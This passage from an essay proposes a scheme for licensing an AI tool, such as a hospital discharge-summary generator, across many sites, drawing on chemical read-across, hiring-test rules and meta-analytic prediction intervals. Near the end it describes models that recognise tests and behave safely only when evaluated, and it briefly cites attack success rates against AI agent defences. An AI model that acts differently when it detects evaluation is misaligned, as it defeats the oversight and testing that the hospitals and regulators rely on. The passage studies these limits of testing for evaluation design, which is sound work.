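| Step | Existing practice it borrows | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each context by attributes that change behaviour or harm | Job analysis in hiring | A list of seven attributes for AI |
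| Group contexts that share causes of failure | Grouping of chemicals | A written reason why AI failures should be similar |
| Write conditions of use | Assumptions that makers of car parts pass on to carmakers | A measured standard for human review |
| Test the hardest cases and a random sample of contexts | Testing the extremes of a range of medicines, and survey sampling | Using both for one licence |
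| Estimate the failure rate in the next context | Meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies | Basing the licence on this estimate instead of the average |
| Run a bridging test in each new context | Tests under the FDA's change control plans | A pass mark chosen to catch large differences |
| Name the changes that end the licence | Review of old studies of hiring tests | A specific response to each change |

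### Describing contexts

| Attribute | Question to ask | A difference that could split a category |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | What happens because of the output? | One hospital only files the summary, while another lets the tool order follow-up tests |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo a mistake before it does harm? | Staff can move a wrong appointment, but a patient may already have taken a wrong dose |
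| Checks | Who could notice an error, and do they have the time and knowledge? | The signing physician treated the patient, or has never met them |
| Users | Who writes the input and who reads the output? | Physicians or patients |
| Tools | What can the system open, send or change? | It can read the drug chart, or also edit it |
| Data | Which patients, languages and records does it handle? | Adults or children |
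| Scale | How many people could one fault reach? | One clinic or forty hospitals |

Users, tools and data can change how often a model fails, as the experiments with ordinary users, agents and document search showed. Reversibility, checks and scale mainly change how much harm the same failure does. Two hospitals that differ only in scale could therefore share a measured error rate, but the larger one might need a stricter limit on errors.

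### Grouping contexts: the example of chemicals

Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because thousands of substances are on sale and testing each for every hazard would take too long and use too many animals. The OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals* allows some chemicals in a group to go untested for some hazards, as long as regulators can estimate those hazards from the data for the whole group. Read-across means using one chemical's test result to estimate a missing result for a similar chemical.

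Companies use read-across for at least one property in about 75% of registration files under the EU's main chemicals law, according to slides published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025). In principle, a read-across result should be good enough to use in the same way as a result from the standard test.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) accepted only 49% of 304 read-across arguments in testing proposals that companies submitted between 2008 and 2023. It accepted arguments based on a group of chemicals more often than those based on a single similar chemical. A rejection means only that the company failed to show that the chemicals behave alike; they may still do so. In a presentation on common deficiencies, ECHA blames weak scientific justification and poor documentation.

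In *Board of Appeal's latest decision* (2014), a press release about a ruling on read-across, ECHA says that companies must explain how and why the similar structures of two chemicals lead to similar properties, as well as showing that the structures are similar and the properties probably are. That explanation was missing in the case the Board ruled on. ECHA's assessment framework also requires companies to define the impurities in every member of a group, because a difference in impurities can change what a chemical does and so undermine the explanation.

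The hospital network could write the same kind of explanation, arguing for example that omissions depend mainly on the length and layout of the patient's notes, so omission rates should be similar wherever hospitals use the same tool and the same form for notes. Testers can check that claim, and if wards with long stays have far more omissions, the network can put them in a separate category. The equivalent of an impurity might be one extra line that a hospital's IT department added to the tool's instructions.

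Chemists are also relying less on chemical structure alone. The OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals, Third Edition* covers using measured biological effects to form groups and new ways to quantify how well read-across performs. The equivalent for AI would be to give the same test cases to the system in several hospitals and compare the failures, instead of comparing product descriptions.

### Writing conditions of use

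The conditions state what must remain true for the assessment to apply, much as the maker of a safety element out of context lists its assumptions for the carmaker. For the discharge-summary tool they might be:

- The hospital uses the tested model version, instructions and data connections.
- The patients are adults leaving medical wards, and the notes are in English.
- The physician who signs has treated the patient and checks no more than fifteen drafts in a shift.
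- Physicians catch at least 80% of the errors that the hospital plants in drafts as a test.

American rules on hiring tests show how to write conditions for borrowing evidence. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, apply when an employer's selection method puts one race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage. The employer may have to show that the test is valid, for example that scores predict job performance. *Use of other validity studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000) lets an employer rely on another employer's study under three main conditions. The study must clearly show that the test is valid. Analyses of both jobs must show that workers perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study must have examined fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the borrower's labour market, although the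 rules allow a temporary exception if the borrower cannot feasibly do its own fairness study.

Even then, the employer can't rely on the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No assumption of validity* (2016) also rules out assuming a test is valid based on its name or any promotional literature.

These conditions suit AI well. Under the requirement to analyse both jobs, a hospital would have to describe its own wards, not just read the developer's description of the test sites. The fairness condition would require a hospital with many patients over 85 to have results for that age group.

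### Real differences and differences due to chance

From about 1925 into the 1970s, many psychologists believed that a hiring test's ability to predict performance was specific to each situation, so evidence from one situation could not carry over to another (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). Studies of the same test in similar jobs kept giving different results.

In 1977 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that much of this variation might not be real. Small studies give different answers by chance, even when the workplaces don't differ. They developed a statistical model to estimate how much variation would remain without distortions like this. If little remained, an employer could use a test in a new setting without a new study.

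The hospital network could easily fall for the same illusion. Suppose every ward has a true error rate of 1%, and each reviews 100 summaries. By chance, about 37% of wards would find no errors, and 26% would find two or more. A manager might conclude that some wards are much safer than others and insist on separate assessments, even though their true error rates are the same.

The opposite mistake is to assume that all the remaining variation is also due to chance or error. Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017) tested that assumption in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, using 741 pooled results from 24 articles about hiring and other workplace topics. As their title suggests, they think psychologists have been too quick to generalise. The network should therefore estimate how much its hospitals really differ, without assuming that they are all alike or that each is unique.

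The US government has begun to abandon the Uniform Guidelines, mainly for legal reasons. In June 2026 the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that their requirements for validation studies conflict with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. It also objected to the burden on employers, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study of whether a test predicts work performance. The opinion does not change the law, and courts must still follow Supreme Court precedent, as SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out. But the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the department's copy of the guidelines on 26 October. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its own copy, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw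 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The federal personnel office, OPM, dropped the guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. This history shows that rules for reusing evidence can lose official support if they require a lot of paperwork, but not that evidence fails to carry over between similar jobs. A scheme for AI could lose support for the same reason.

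### Testing the hardest cases

If a tablet comes in strengths of 50, 75 and 100 mg, a drug company testing how long it keeps may fully test only the weakest and the strongest. This method, called bracketing, is part of an international guideline, ICH Q1D. It assumes that the extremes represent everything between them. According to the copy published by the FDA, bracketing is not appropriate if the company can't show that the strengths it chose are the extremes.

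Public examples of bracketing going wrong are hard to find, perhaps because companies seldom publish these tests. But the warning is important for AI, where the worst case may lie between the extremes. Suppose the discharge-summary tool reads short records whole and splits very long ones into sections. Its worst omissions might be in records just short enough to be read whole, and a test of only the shortest and longest records would miss them. Bracketing would also require too many tests, because seven attributes with two extremes each would give the network 128 combinations.

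Hard cases are still worth testing because they can reveal a serious failure quickly. The network could include complicated patients, the busiest shifts, records near every limit in the conditions of use, and failures that other hospitals have reported. But these results don't reliably show how often the tool fails in ordinary work, so the network also needs a random sample. It should list every hospital that might use the tool, choose test sites from the list at random, and then randomly select ordinary summaries at each site.

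*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a safety test supports conclusions about untested conditions only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent real use, and good performance extends beyond the particular examples in the test. Random sampling helps make the inputs representative. Checking whether good performance extends beyond the test examples requires fresh cases that the developer hasn't seen, since the developer might otherwise have fixed only the failures on a known list.

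### How many contexts to test

Suppose the network chooses k hospitals at random, tests each one thoroughly, and all of them pass. Some of the others might still fail. If a share q of all hospitals would fail, the chance that k randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − q)^k. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Hospitals tested, all passing | Share of hospitals that might still fail |
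|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

Even if all ten tested hospitals pass, a quarter of all hospitals could still fail. The formula assumes a very large number of hospitals. In a network of forty, the bound is slightly better, but as many as nine of the thirty untested hospitals might still fail.

The calculation also assumes that each pass is correct. If the limit is 2% and each hospital checks only 100 summaries, a hospital with a true error rate of 4% would still find two errors or fewer, and so pass, about 23% of the time.

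### Why a good average is not enough

An estimate that uses the actual failure rates and the differences between them is better than a count of passes and failures, which omits how good or bad each result was.

Suppose each of the ten hospitals checks about 700 signed summaries, and the network will accept serious omissions in no more than 2% of them. The typical rate is 1%. Rates this low often differ by multiples, so statisticians convert them to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. A rate of 1% becomes −4.60.

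Suppose also that the hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, which is the between-context variation. About two-thirds of hospitals would then have true rates between 0.45% and 2.2%. The average has a standard error of 0.28, partly because the network tested only ten hospitals and partly because each checked a limited number of summaries. The 95% intervals are:

Average: −4.60 ± 2.31 × 0.28, or about 0.5% to 1.9%

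Next hospital: −4.60 ± 2.31 × √(0.8² + 0.28²), or about 0.14% to 6.7%

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of hospitals. This distribution allows for the difficulty of estimating variation from so few hospitals. The first interval probably contains the average, and the second, called a prediction interval, probably contains the rate at one more randomly chosen hospital.

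The average is within the 2% limit, but the licence fails because the next hospital's rate could be more than three times the limit. On these figures, about one in five untested hospitals would exceed the limit. A report that gave only the average would be accurate but would mislead the thirty hospitals waiting to adopt the tool.

More testing wouldn't solve this. Even with thousands of test sites, the upper end for the next hospital would be about 4.6%, because the hospitals really do differ. The network could improve the tool until the typical rate was about 0.3%. It could also find out why the hospitals differ and narrow the category, but with ten test sites the standard deviation would have to fall to about a third of its current size. If the worst hospitals are those where physicians sign for patients they haven't met, requiring the signing physician to have treated the patient might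 achieve much of that reduction.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and developers seldom publish the results needed to replace it with a real one. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) is an exception. It used 55 file-handling tasks to set up a defence for AI agents, then tested the defence unchanged on eight other kinds of tool, including a database and an online shop. The overall rate of successful attacks on the new tools was within 6.1 percentage points of the rate on the file tasks for all three families of models. This is encouraging, but the rate for a single tool was as high as 13.3%, and a six-point difference would be far too large for a hospital with a 2% limit.

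### When the new context is a different kind

The prediction interval applies to another hospital from the same network. If a children's hospital abroad wants to use the tool, the network needs a different argument, and two theoretical results set out what that argument would have to establish.

The first is a bound that the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It covers systems that sort inputs into two classes, such as a checker that labels each summary complete or incomplete:

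error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + D + λ

D is a distance between the two settings. Any two checkers that the same method could produce disagree at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest total error across both settings that any single checker of this type could achieve. If the old error is 1%, D is 4% and λ is 1%, the new error is at most 6%.

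A hospital can estimate D fairly easily from its own records, without knowing which summaries are complete, but it can't estimate λ that way. λ is large when the two settings need different answers to the same input. For example, a children's hospital counts a missing vaccination record as a serious omission and a hospital for adults doesn't, so an assessment may not transfer between them even if their records look similar.

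The bound seldom gives a useful number for language models. They are so flexible that D may be close to 100%, and then the bound guarantees nothing. It also doesn't cover an agent whose actions change its later inputs. The bound is still useful because it shows that one term remains unknown even when the error rate is low and the inputs are similar.

The second result is the theory of transportability, developed by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that it tells researchers when they can formally justify applying a causal effect from one setting to another. In a simple case, the formula is:

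P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is using the tool, y is a serious omission and z is a feature of the patients, such as length of stay. do(x) means that the hospital introduces the tool, as in an experiment. P refers to the tested hospitals and P\* to the new one. To apply the formula, testers measure the failure rate for each kind of patient and then reweight the results to match the new hospital's mix of patients.

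Suppose the tool causes a serious omission in 0.5% of summaries for short stays and 3% for long ones. At the tested hospitals, 80% of stays are short, so the overall rate is 1%. At the new hospital only 30% are short, so the overall rate would be 2.25%, which is over the limit even though the rates for short and long stays are the same as before.

The formula works only if, among patients with the same length of stay, no other difference between the hospitals affects the result. If the new hospital's physicians also have less time to check drafts, the estimate will be too low. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates a case where the relevant feature is programmers' years of experience and the result is how much AI helps them find defects. A hospital has to argue for its choice of features because, unlike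 a researcher running a simulation, it doesn't already know which ones matter. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) advises against substituting evidence of general robustness for that argument when the claim is causal.

### Bridging tests

A hospital joining the category would first confirm that it meets the conditions of use. It would then run a bridging test, which can be small because it only has to detect a large departure from the earlier results. For example, the hospital could check 100 randomly chosen summaries and stop for a full assessment if it found four or more serious omissions.

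| True rate at the new hospital | Chance that the test stops it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 4% | 57% |
| 6.7% | 91% |

This test would rarely fail a typical hospital and would catch most of the worst ones. But it would pass more than two in five hospitals with twice the permitted rate, so it can't make up for too much variation within a category. The new hospital should also run a set of hard cases and plant errors in some drafts, because a random sample of summaries reveals little about rare problems or how well physicians review the drafts.

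After an update from the vendor, hospitals already using the tool would need bridging tests. The network could test some hospitals after one update and others after the next. Drug companies use a similar design, called matrixing, in which they test different samples at different times. ICH Q1D, as published by the European medicines regulator (EMA), says that companies using this design should consider how variable their data are. A network whose hospitals differ greatly would likewise have less reason to leave any out. Each test should use the original results as its baseline, to avoid the gradual decline possible in chains of medical devices.

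### Changes that end a licence

The American hiring rules give little help in deciding when evidence is too old. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), there are "no absolutes", and employers should consider changes in the job and the labour market. That is sensible for jobs, which usually change slowly, but AI systems can change overnight, so the network should decide in advance how it will respond.

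| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Physicians stop checking drafts, or the tool gains the power to act on them | The licence ends, and the new use needs its own assessment |
| The hospital wants to include children or another untested group | The licence doesn't cover them until tests do |
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes the instructions or data sources | The hospital runs a bridging test before switching |
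| Physicians have too many drafts to check, or miss too many planted errors | The hospital suspends use until it meets the condition again |
| Monitoring shows an error rate above the limit | The licence ends at that hospital, and the network checks the others |
| The tool causes a serious harm of a kind nobody expected | All forty hospitals pause until someone knows whether they share the cause |
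| A year passes without a test | The hospital repeats the bridging test |

A network might reasonably choose stricter or more lenient responses, but writing them down early matters more than exactly what they are, because staff soon come to depend on a tool that saves them time. FedRAMP found it hard to refuse Microsoft's GCC High after several agencies had adopted it, and a hospital would find it just as hard to switch off a tool during a busy winter.

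### Samples that are not random

All these calculations assume that the network chose its test sites at random, which seldom happens. Hospitals usually volunteer, and volunteers tend to have keen physicians and good computer systems, so ten passes among them don't justify the 26% bound for other hospitals. Choosing sites by lot would help, as would publishing the attributes of any hospital that declined to take part. Statistical methods can also correct for differences between the sample and the target, but only if those differences were recorded. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops one such method for evaluations of generative AI.

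For a chatbot, it isn't clear what a random sample would be, because what a user types next depends on the previous answer, the interface and the user's own choices. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that evaluators have to explain which population or kind of interaction their test represents and why it suits the intended use. Without that justification, it says, nobody can defend a benchmark average as a guarantee. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat each trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

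A model can also behave differently under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes this formally as an internal switch that turns on for at most a share ε of test inputs but for at least a share δ of real ones. The model looks safe whenever the switch is off. If ε is one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of never turning the switch on, even if one real input in twenty does. The paper is concerned with models that recognise tests, but the condition could also be a heading that appears only on one hospital's forms. Testing at that hospital would reveal a problem caused by the heading, but it might miss one caused by the model recognising tests, because the model could recognise that test too.

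### Harms too rare for the sample

The ten hospitals checked 7,000 summaries between them. If none contained a fatal error, the true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as about one in 2,300, or about 170 a year in a network that produces 400,000 summaries annually. Even that bound is optimistic if the hospitals differ, because 7,000 summaries from ten hospitals provide less information than 7,000 from across the whole network. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the network would need about 300,000 summaries without a fatal error.

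These rare cases can determine whether a system is safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that a few strong deviations may completely change the verdict on a model's safety. They would hardly affect an average over ordinary cases.

For such harms the network needs safeguards that it can test directly, such as pharmacy software that blocks a drug the patient is allergic to. The network can enter thousands of invented prescriptions and count how many the software blocks, without waiting for a real case.
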